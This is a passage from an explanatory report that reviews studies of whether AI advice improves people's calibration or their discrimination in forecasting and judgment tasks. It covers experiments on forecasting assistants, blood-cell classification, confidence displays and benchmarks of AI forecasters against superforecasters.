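Both assistants reduced the average error significantly, the helpful one by 24% and the biased one by 28%. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The question about the Bitcoin network's computing power strongly affected this result. Many people seem to have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, so their answers were far too low. The biased assistant tended to overshoot, which happened to help here. Without that question, the helpful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). But the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

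These results can't be split into calibration and discrimination, because participants gave a single number for each question in the main task, with no probability or range to compare with how often something happened. Dimitriadis and Puke could split the errors of point forecasts of inflation because they had 154 quarterly forecasts of the same quantity. Here, participants forecast six unrelated quantities with one outcome each, which isn't enough to fit the correction needed for a split. Participants gave probabilities only for three questions before the main task, which the researchers used to measure skill. The researchers found no sign that the assistants helped less skilled forecasters more, but three questions are a very rough test of skill.

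The experiment also can't show that people forecast better with AI than without it, because every group had a chatbot. It compares an assistant that gives numbers with one that refuses to. The researchers thought the weaker chatbot was unlikely to have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been without it, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this.

### Why biased advice reduced errors

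Surprisingly, an assistant designed to mislead made people more accurate. The researchers suggest that discussing the questions in numerical terms, and thinking harder as a result, may have mattered more than the quality of the assistant's forecasts. The errors on individual questions are some evidence for this. The biased assistant's forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, while the helpful one's was only 4% too low. Yet people with the biased assistant had smaller errors, so most of them can't simply have copied its forecast.

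A simpler explanation is that any roughly sensible number helps people who don't know the scale. Someone who doesn't know whether the world has ten thousand or ten million flights a day can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so advice that is 46% too high is a great improvement. The average error depends heavily on such wild guesses, even after trimming.

Medians, which are much less sensitive to wild guesses, gave a different result. Without the Bitcoin question, the error based on medians was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 with the helpful assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. On those five questions, the biased assistant lowered the average error but nearly doubled the median-based error. It seems to have prevented some very bad answers while making ordinary answers worse. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the biased assistant had the lowest median-based error too, at 0.41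 against 0.55 for the control group.

This benefit may not carry over to probability forecasts. Probabilities are limited to the range from 0% to 100%, whereas an estimate of a number of flights can be off by a factor of a hundred, so there are fewer wild guesses for biased advice to prevent. An overconfident assistant could also cause extreme errors by persuading people to be certain. An experiment on point estimates can't detect the resulting damage to calibration.

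The trial also used a model that is now old. GPT-4-Turbo had no web access, and its training data ended in April 2023, seven months before the experiment. AI forecasters have since come much closer to the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With assistants this good, an ordinary user might do better by copying the assistant's forecast than by adjusting it.

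### A pilot study with newer models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked students and other adults in Berkeley, California, for probabilities on 30 contracts from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events. The contracts resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three, and each team answered ten of the questions. Team members discussed the questions but entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and fourteen could use one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro.

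Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" adopted the model's answer with little thought of their own, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always forecasting 50% would score 25.

| | Number of people | Score (lower is better) | 95% confidence interval |
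|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| The four models alone | – | 5.5 | – |

The market's forecasts scored 3.5, slightly better than the Cyborgs' 3.8, although Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or beat the market. The Automators scored nearly twice as badly as the models, so they can't have copied the models' answers exactly.

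These differences are large, but Ming didn't assign people to a style. The Cyborgs also scored higher than the other AI users on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Sorting people into styles after they had finished working also leaves room for judgment about who belongs in which group. Ming calls the comparisons between styles descriptive rather than causal, and is preparing a larger study with the styles defined in advance.

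The comparison least affected by the sorting is between everyone who had AI and everyone who didn't. The average for the 42 people with AI, weighted by group size, is about 13.6, against 14.7 for people without it. Among those with AI, a few very bad forecasters offset most of the others' gains. Judging by the published intervals, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 1.8, or more after allowing for people working in teams. The pilot therefore gives no clear evidence that access to AI helped on average.

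There are also signs of problems in the data. Ming excluded one person whose Brier score was −0.005, but Brier scores can't be negative, so there was an error in recording or calculation. The scores of people without AI also vary surprisingly little, with a confidence interval that implies a standard deviation of less than 1 point between people. Over ten questions, luck alone should produce a much larger standard deviation, about 6 points for the calibrated forecaster who used five different probabilities and had an expected score of 17 on this scale. Ming notes the low variance but doesn't explain it.

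Ming also does not say whether participants could look up the market's price. Anyone who copied it would have scored about 3.5, close to the Cyborgs' score, without any skill in working with AI.

### What a total score can reveal

Ming doesn't report calibration or discrimination, but the totals limit what they could have been. Rearranging Murphy's formula gives

$$\text{calibration error} = \text{score} - (\text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution})$$

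Resolution can't be negative or exceed the uncertainty term, which is at most 25 on this scale. The bracket is therefore between 0 and 25, so the calibration error is between the score minus 25 and the score. The table also gives the limits on resolution if half of the events happened, when the maximum is 25.

| | Score | Calibration error | Resolution if half of the events happened |
|---|---|---|---|
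| People without AI | 14.7 | 0 to 14.7 | 10.3 to 25 |
| Automators | 10.4 | 0 to 10.4 | 14.6 to 25 |
| Validators | 31.7 | 6.7 to 31.7 | 0 to 25 |
| Cyborgs | 3.8 | 0 to 3.8 | 21.2 to 25 |
| The four models alone | 5.5 | 0 to 5.5 | 19.5 to 25 |

The Validators' calibration error exceeded their resolution by at least 6.7. Even if they had no resolution, their stated probabilities were typically at least 26 percentage points from the observed frequencies, since the square root of 0.067 is 0.26. The excess was larger if fewer than half of the events happened. With a base rate of 30%, for example, the uncertainty term is 21 and the excess is 10.7.

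The Validators could have scored this badly and still had some ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Suppose that half of the events happened, and that people always said either 0% or 100% and were wrong 31.7% of the time with each answer. Their score would be 31.7, with a calibration error of 10.0 and a resolution of 3.3. They would be right about two thirds of the time but far too sure of themselves. This would fit Ming's description of people who used the model to strengthen their own view instead of challenging it. It is only one possibility, though, and the confidence interval includes 25, the score for always saying 50%, so similar people in a new study might do no worse than that.

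The Cyborgs' low score is more informative, because it requires both good calibration and good resolution. Their calibration error was at most 3.8, and if half of the events happened, they achieved at least 85% of the possible resolution. But it still isn't clear which component made them better than people without AI, who could in theory have had perfect resolution and a calibration error of 14.7. The 40/60 forecaster, for example, always distinguished wet days from dry ones but scored 16 on this scale. Real forecasters are unlikely to be like that, but we would need the individual probabilities and outcomes to rule it out.

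Ming also gave 30 other people a model that withheld answers and asked questions instead. People who would have been Automators scored 14.9 with it, almost the same as people without AI. This suggests that the Automators' advantage came from the model's forecasts, not from thinking more carefully because they had a model to talk to. *AI-Augmented Predictions* favored the opposite explanation for the success of its biased assistant. But the model that withheld answers was also one of the weakest, and its users rated their satisfaction with it at only 1 or 2 out of 10, so withholding answers may not be the only reason for their score.

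### Do people pick up a model's errors?

An assistant can improve people's discrimination only if it has information they lack or don't use. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a person who doesn't know exactly how good the AI is and wants to be sure that listening to it will help. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, giving the AI a small weight is certain to help, as long as its forecasts contain a known minimum of information. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human forecaster. In data from real forecasting questions, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

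People who consult models may also adopt the models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions that had already resolved. All three gave probabilities that were, on average, 7 to 14 percentage points too high.

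To see whether forecasters had moved towards the models, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The community forecast on these questions did tend to move in the models' direction. But the models were often right, and people also learn more as time passes, so both could have been moving towards the truth independently. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

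$$\text{shift} = -0.015 + 0.061\,(\text{outcome} - \text{old forecast}) + 0.023\,(\text{model forecast} - \text{old forecast})$$

Suppose the community forecast was 40%, the models' forecast is 60%, and the event happened. The predicted shift is then 2.6 percentage points, of which the models' influence accounts for only 0.5. That influence was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro also took the new community forecast from just after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and none of the three models existed, so the regression tests whether forecasters had quickly moved towards the forecasts of models released much later. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the 568 questions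 against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model.

Spiro also compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, people overestimated the same kinds of events as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both gave probabilities averaging 25 points too high. On questions that resolved later, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned their biases from human writing, and that forecasters may then have begun to correct for those biases. But the later figure for technology is based on only eight questions, and the change in the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.92).

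These average errors measure one part of calibration. If forecasts are too high by $b$ on average, calibration error is at least $b^2$, because the average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. An average error of 25 points therefore implies a calibration error of at least 0.0625. But forecasts can be right on average and still be badly calibrated, such as when they are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The average error also doesn't measure discrimination.

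Spiro found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and concludes that the models work almost as a single source, so asking a second or third one adds little. But the correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because errors on yes-or-no questions tend to go in the same direction even when the forecasters know quite different things. When an event happens, for example, every forecast below 100% was too low. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, averaging two people's forecasts doubled the resolution, even though the errors of those two forecasts have a correlation of 0.67.

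## When AI advises on other judgments, do people become better calibrated or better at telling cases apart?

Forecasting experiments produce few outcomes because researchers have to wait for each event. Tasks with known answers, such as judging medical images or answering trivia questions, can produce far more data, and the clearest evidence on both calibration and discrimination comes from one of these tasks. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, novices practised judging blood cells while seeing a cautious AI's probabilities. They were better calibrated afterwards, but there was no clear sign that the AI had made them better at telling the cells apart.

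### The blood-cell experiment

The researchers recruited 300 US adults online and showed each of them 40 labeled examples. Half were blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many, and half were other white blood cells. Participants then stated the probability that each new cell was a blast, in three phases. In the first, they judged 100 cells and saw the true type after each answer. In the second, they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each answer instead. The third phase tested them without feedback or AI, and the analysis used their answers on 120 cells. Participants knew that half the cells in each phase were blasts. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus was one minus their Brier score in the last phase, so they could expect the best chance of winning if they reported the probabilities they believed.

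Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time, but the predictions took a different form in each of three randomly assigned groups:

- The first group saw the classifier's original probabilities. Its developers had trained it to predict the average probability given by skilled human annotators, so its probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate system. Their calibration error was 0.036.
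- The second group saw recalibrated probabilities, with a calibration error of only 0.005. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The third group saw only a category, "Blast" or "Non-Blast".

Recalibration never moved a prediction across 50%, so the three displays were equally accurate. The table gives each group's estimated averages in the first and last phases.

| | Original probabilities | Recalibrated probabilities | Category only |
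|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, before and after AI | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.067 → 0.067 |
| Resolution, before and after AI | 0.058 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.047 → 0.052 |
| Accuracy, before and after AI | 70% → 74% | 69% → 72% | 67% → 70% |
| Log-odds slope, before and after AI (1 is ideal) | 0.291 → 0.547 | 0.275 → 0.276 | 0.285 → 0.333 |

Calibration error fell only in the group that saw the original probabilities, by an estimated 0.020 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030). That group improved by 0.021 relative to the category group and by 0.026 relative to the recalibrated group, and the intervals for both differences excluded zero.

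Resolution also rose in the original group, by 0.010, but the differences from the other groups were only 0.006 and 0.008, and both intervals included zero. The display could still have improved discrimination by nearly as much as it improved calibration, because the intervals extend to 0.014 and 0.017. By the point estimates, about three quarters of the original group's advantage in total score came from calibration.

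Even the small gain in resolution may be partly an artifact of people using more of the probability scale. People who saw the cautious probabilities gave fewer extreme answers afterwards, so their answers probably fell into more of the researchers' five bins, and each additional bin adds about 0.002 to measured resolution by chance.

Adding up the components gives a rough average Brier score for each group. The original group's score improved from about 0.255 to 0.223. The other groups ended at about 0.257 and 0.265. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, but were so overconfident that they scored slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% for every cell.

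### From stated probabilities to real ones

The log-odds slope in the table describes how people were miscalibrated. Log-odds are another way to write a probability $x$, as $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit towards 100%. The researchers fitted a straight line between the log-odds of the stated probability $x$ and those of the actual frequency $P$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha \ln\frac{x}{1-x} + \beta$$

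A perfectly calibrated person has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the actual frequencies are closer to 50% than the stated probabilities, so the person is over-extreme. $\beta$ measures a general tendency to state probabilities that are too low or too high. This tendency was small in this experiment.

In the original group, the average slope rose from 0.291 to 0.547. Ignoring $\beta$, when a person with the first slope says 95%, the cell is a blast about 70% of the time. With the second slope, it is a blast about 83% of the time. The participants had therefore corrected only part of their over-extremity.

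The slope would also rise if people gave equally extreme answers but became better at telling cells apart, but in the original group the answers became less extreme. In the first phase, almost half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. By the last phase, that share had fallen below 40% in the original group and had hardly changed in the other two.

### Did people learn which cells deserve more certainty?

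People can become less extreme by moving every answer towards 50%, which improves calibration but adds no information, or by becoming more cautious about difficult cells in particular, which would improve discrimination. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, because changing 95% to 60% on a difficult cell leaves the answer on the same side of 50%.

Resolution can partly show how well judgments tell cases apart, but it reduces a set of judgments to one number. The paper's supplement gives an example of two perfectly calibrated systems with the same resolution of 1/12. One assigns a probability of 0% to a sixth of the cells, 100% to another sixth and 50% to the rest. The other assigns about 21% to half of the cells and 79% to the other half. The first system is more useful to a doctor who intervenes at a probability of 25%, and the second to one who intervenes at 50%.

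The researchers therefore compared the full distributions of judgments before and after people saw the AI. They first used the fitted line to recalibrate each person's answers in each phase. If someone had only moved every answer towards 50%, recalibration would undo the change. Any additional spread that remained would mean that the answers contained more information. A calibrated distribution that can be produced by spreading out another without changing its average is at least as useful as the other for every decision. It is called more informative in Blackwell's sense, which matches the idea of sufficiency in Bröcker's work.

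After recalibration, the judgments in the last phase were slightly more spread out than those in the first, but by about the same amount in all three groups. One of those groups had seen only categories, which gave no indication of which cells were difficult. So people in the original group seem to have adopted the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells called for more of it. The evidence for this is weaker than for the calibration result, because the researchers did not preregister the analysis and compared the curves only by eye.

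### Why the worst-calibrated display taught best

The recalibrated display described the classifier well but was a poor guide to how confident novices should be. Near-certainty is usually justified for a system that is right 94% of the time, but not for someone who is right 70% of the time. A novice who is 98% confident and then sees 97% from the AI has no reason to become more cautious. A perfect classifier's calibrated probabilities would all be 0% or 100%, which is the same as giving people the right answers, and earlier research had found that this kind of feedback does not improve calibration. The original display showed a level of certainty closer to what the novices' own ability justified.

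Even if this explanation is right, miscalibrated displays may not be better for teaching in general. An expert as accurate as the classifier might learn more from the recalibrated display, and the original one might harm a novice who was already too cautious. The experiment tested neither case.

The study also tested only one visual task and one classifier, with novices who finished in about an hour. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last until the next day or carry over to other judgments. The researchers didn't include a group that was simply told to be less certain, so it's also unknown how much more seeing probabilities helps than a one-sentence warning would. They don't recommend misleading people about an AI's real certainty, and they suggest keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labeling any altered version made for teaching.

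### People's confidence moves towards the AI's

If people imitate an AI's level of certainty, the effect on their calibration should depend on how sure the AI is and how good they are at the task. This fits the results of Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *As Confidence Aligns*. They gave 270 people short profiles from census data and asked them to judge whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year and to state their confidence in each answer, from 51% to 100%.

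Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so its overall confidence matched its accuracy. The participants' own answers were right 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change significantly between stages.

People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the second stage and was still closer in the third stage than in the first. This happened whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Immediate feedback on the right answers weakened the effect. Among people who received it, confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's in the third stage than in the first.

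This drift worsened calibration for most people. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their own accuracy. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident, and a small move towards the AI's confidence would help them too.

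Li and colleagues also report that among the 201, the people whose confidence was closest to the AI's had the highest ECE. That is almost true by definition, because if two overconfident people are equally accurate, the more confident one is worse calibrated. A more serious problem is that every participant used the AI. Most started out less confident than the AI, so any increase in confidence from practice alone would also have moved them towards its level. The blood-cell experiment is better evidence because its researchers randomly varied how certain the same AI appeared.

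Li and colleagues compared confidence and accuracy across people, but did not measure how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). In the next two stages, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.03, neither significant. They describe this as poorer calibration, but it is a loss of discrimination, because confidence no longer helped to identify the better judges.

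An AI can also make people both more accurate and more overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their performance by about 4 points.

### Overconfident advice can improve decisions

Cautious probabilities helped people who later had to judge alone, but exaggerated probabilities can work better when people can see the advice while deciding. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) studied four tasks, each with two possible answers: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment and a person's income level. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then change their answer.

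The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People changed their answers only about half the time after seeing it. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network on this behavior and used it to find the exaggeration that should lead to the best final answers. If the original confidence in the advised answer has log-odds $A$, the confidence they showed was

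$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(aA+b)}}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the advice is unchanged. A larger $a$ makes confidence rise faster, and $b$ sets a minimum, so with $b=1$ people never see a confidence below 73%. The best version had a large $b$, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice shown with low confidence.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then randomly gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated advice. Among British participants, exaggerating the advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. Across all American and British participants, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

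People had been giving too little weight to advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. In the earlier data, they identified 64% of the painting periods correctly on their own, while the advice was right 90% of the time. Exaggerating the advice made them follow it more, so their final answers used more of its information. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right only 78% of the time. If the advice had been less accurate than the person, exaggerating it would probably have done harm.

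Vodrahalli and colleagues did not measure whether people's final answers were calibrated. They report that people became more confident in the correct answer, but their measure counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If someone is right 75% of the time and always places the slider a distance $c$ from the middle, the average is

$$0.75c - 0.25c = 0.5c$$

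Doubling $c$ doubles the result even if the person has learned nothing. Exaggeration can improve the score on this measure, as it can with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, so the score could improve while calibration got worse.

The result is compatible with the blood-cell experiment, because exaggerated advice can improve a decision now by making people listen, while also teaching them to be overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues say their method isn't ready for practical use, partly because it can mislead people. Their participants had no feedback on individual answers, and people who used such a system for longer might learn to discount its confidence.

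### Who benefits most from advice?

Calibration can also affect how much people gain from an AI, because they need to know when to trust their own judgment. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that AI helped less able people more. Among people of equal ability, those with more accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more. They estimate that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if miscalibration were eliminated.

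The study had 732 participants, according to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* They looked at photographs and stated the probability that the person shown was over 21. The researchers measured calibration by comparing each participant's average confidence with their accuracy, which detects general overconfidence but misses errors that cancel out.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for the same pattern in 227 radiologists, using data from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and gave a probability for each possible finding, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. Martin counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the average probability given by five experts.

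Radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Martin found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from AI (p = 0.026). Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more.

The evidence for a link with calibration depends on the choice of analysis. When Martin measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins, which doesn't let errors in different bins cancel, the association was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.24). It also narrowly missed significance when every radiologist was weighted equally (p = 0.054). These are only associations, so they don't establish that improving radiologists' calibration would make AI more useful to them.

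A half-point gain in accuracy also doesn't show whether AI made the radiologists better calibrated or better at telling patients apart. An analyst could find out from the public data, which include probabilities from both conditions, but would need to treat the three versions of the experiment separately. In one version, 35 radiologists saw the AI's predictions only when they reviewed the same cases a second time, so part of their improvement may have come from looking twice.

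In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers tried to improve people's calibration directly. Participants who received this help ended up more accurate than both the AI (75%) and their own initial answers (78%), while those who didn't ended up no more accurate than the AI. But the participants who received help also did better before they saw any advice, so only part of the benefit may have come from using the AI more wisely.

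Calibration matters less when an algorithm combines the judgments. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), 171 neuroscientists and three language models chose between the real abstract of a study and one with altered results. Adding the human judgments to those of one or more models always improved accuracy, even though the models were more accurate than the people.

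Yáñez and colleagues call both people and models "well-calibrated" because both were right more often when they were more confident. In this report's terms, that is discrimination between right and wrong answers. Their method needed only discrimination because it combined the judgments with a regression that fitted a weight to each participant's confidence, which corrects a confidence scale that is too high or too low. People who weigh an AI's advice against their own opinion have to make this correction themselves.

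### Signal detection: sensitivity and threshold

Many studies of AI advice record only yes-or-no answers, so they can't measure calibration. They can still use signal detection theory to separate how well people tell cases apart (their *sensitivity*) from how readily they say yes (their *threshold*).

Suppose someone reads news headlines and flags the ones they think are false. The theory assumes that each headline gives the reader some amount of evidence that it is false. This evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for true headlines and $d'$, the reader's sensitivity, for false ones. The reader flags a headline whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$.

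We can estimate both numbers from the hit rate $H$, the share of false headlines that the reader flags, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share of true headlines they flag by mistake:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad t = -z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(80\%) \approx 0.84$.

Now suppose the reader starts using an AI fact-checker. Their hit rate rises from 80% to 90%, but their false alarm rate also rises, from 20% to 35%.

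| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 35% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Threshold ($t$) | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy if half the headlines are false | 80% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy if four in five are false | 80% | 85% |

The reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones, only more suspicious. Both pairs of rates lie on practically the same ROC curve, with an AUC of about 0.88. But the AI would appear to reduce accuracy in a study where half the headlines were false and to improve it in one where four in five were.

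The best threshold depends on how common false headlines are. If a share $p$ of them are false and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When half the headlines are false, this gives a threshold of 0.84, the same as the reader's starting threshold. When four in five are false, it gives about 0.02, so the reader is not suspicious enough even with the AI. Lowering the threshold to about 0.02 would raise accuracy to 86%. The best threshold is higher if mistakenly flagging true news is worse than missing false news.

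A bad threshold is like poor calibration in that people can correct it without getting better at telling cases apart. The two still differ, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how often the reader expects to be right. The calculation also assumes two normal distributions of equal width, and a single pair of hit and false alarm rates isn't enough to test that. Asking readers for probabilities would avoid the assumption.

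Another solution is to show people one true and one false statement and ask which is true. If the order is random, a general tendency to be suspicious no longer matters, so accuracy depends on discrimination. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology. After people read a debate between two AI models, each defending one statement, their accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028). When a single AI argued for one of the statements, the false one in half the sessions, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

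The debate seems to have improved discrimination, though perhaps by less than the 16 points suggest. The people who saw it started out worse than chance, so merely making them doubt their beliefs would have raised their accuracy towards 50%.

### Can people tell when an AI is right?

People who use an AI also have to judge whether its answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured both the calibration and the discrimination of these judgments. The 301 participants read a language model's answer to a question, usually with an explanation, and stated the probability that it was right. The researchers compared these probabilities with the model's own confidence, which participants did not see. They calculated that confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

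With ordinary explanations, people were worse calibrated than all three models, mostly because they trusted the answers to multiple-choice questions too much. People's ECE for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29. They were also much worse than the models at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
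| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The gap in AUC may be somewhat exaggerated. The formula in the paper gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer receive the same confidence, whereas the usual formula gives half credit. If the researchers used the formula as written, it would lower people's AUCs more than the models', because people often repeat round numbers such as 80%.

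In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". In signal detection terms, a long explanation lowers people's threshold for believing an answer without improving their sensitivity.

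People became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model's wording matched its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this instead of testing it directly. They showed people every kind of wording regardless of the model's confidence, then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match that confidence.

The blood-cell experiment tested a different kind of discrimination. Its novices had to judge new cells after the AI was gone, while Steyvers's participants could use the model's uncertainty about the answer in front of them. Even so, the Steyvers participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They knew better when to doubt the model but seldom knew enough to replace its answer with a better one. Knowing when to doubt the model would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

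A model can't pass on more information about its mistakes than it has. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUCs for separating right from wrong factual answers are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods and models. People who relied entirely on a model's confidence could not tell right answers from wrong ones any better than this, however clearly the model expressed its uncertainty.

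People can also judge an AI by its record, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with language models, some of which always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful models 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

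Feedback that helps people recognize a bad adviser may barely improve their own calibration. Participants in the blood-cell study saw the right answer after each of their first 100 judgments, but the two groups that were not later shown the cautious probabilities were still about as over-extreme at the end.

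## Where do AI forecasters fall short, in calibration or in discrimination?

AI forecasters seem to lose more accuracy through weak discrimination than through poor calibration, but few studies separate the two. The main benchmarks, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, rank forecasters by total score. On that measure, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters by the end of 2026.

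### How close are they to the best people?

ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from regularly updated statistics (for example, whether expected inflation will be higher in a year's time). The human benchmark is a group of about 40 superforecasters who answered a single round in July 2024.

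In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

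The models seem to have reached parity with superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in that comparison and ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, had found that models outperformed the Metaculus crowd on 464 questions but did much worse than experts.

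Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't prove that they are equal. The superforecasters and the current AI systems haven't answered any of the same questions, so FRI has to estimate the gap by adjusting for difficulty, and it warns that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI accepts the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

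FutureEval doesn't have this problem, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions each season. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with that of the ten best AI systems ("bots"). If the bots gave the event a probability $b$ and the Pros gave it $p$, the bots' score when the event happens is

$$100 \ln\frac{b}{p}$$

as *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the report on the first season, explains. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities of "no". The score is thus the difference between two log scores, multiplied by 100. The table gives the seasons that Wilson lists, with the last column converting each score into probabilities. (Some questions ask for a number instead of a yes or no, so the conversion is approximate.)

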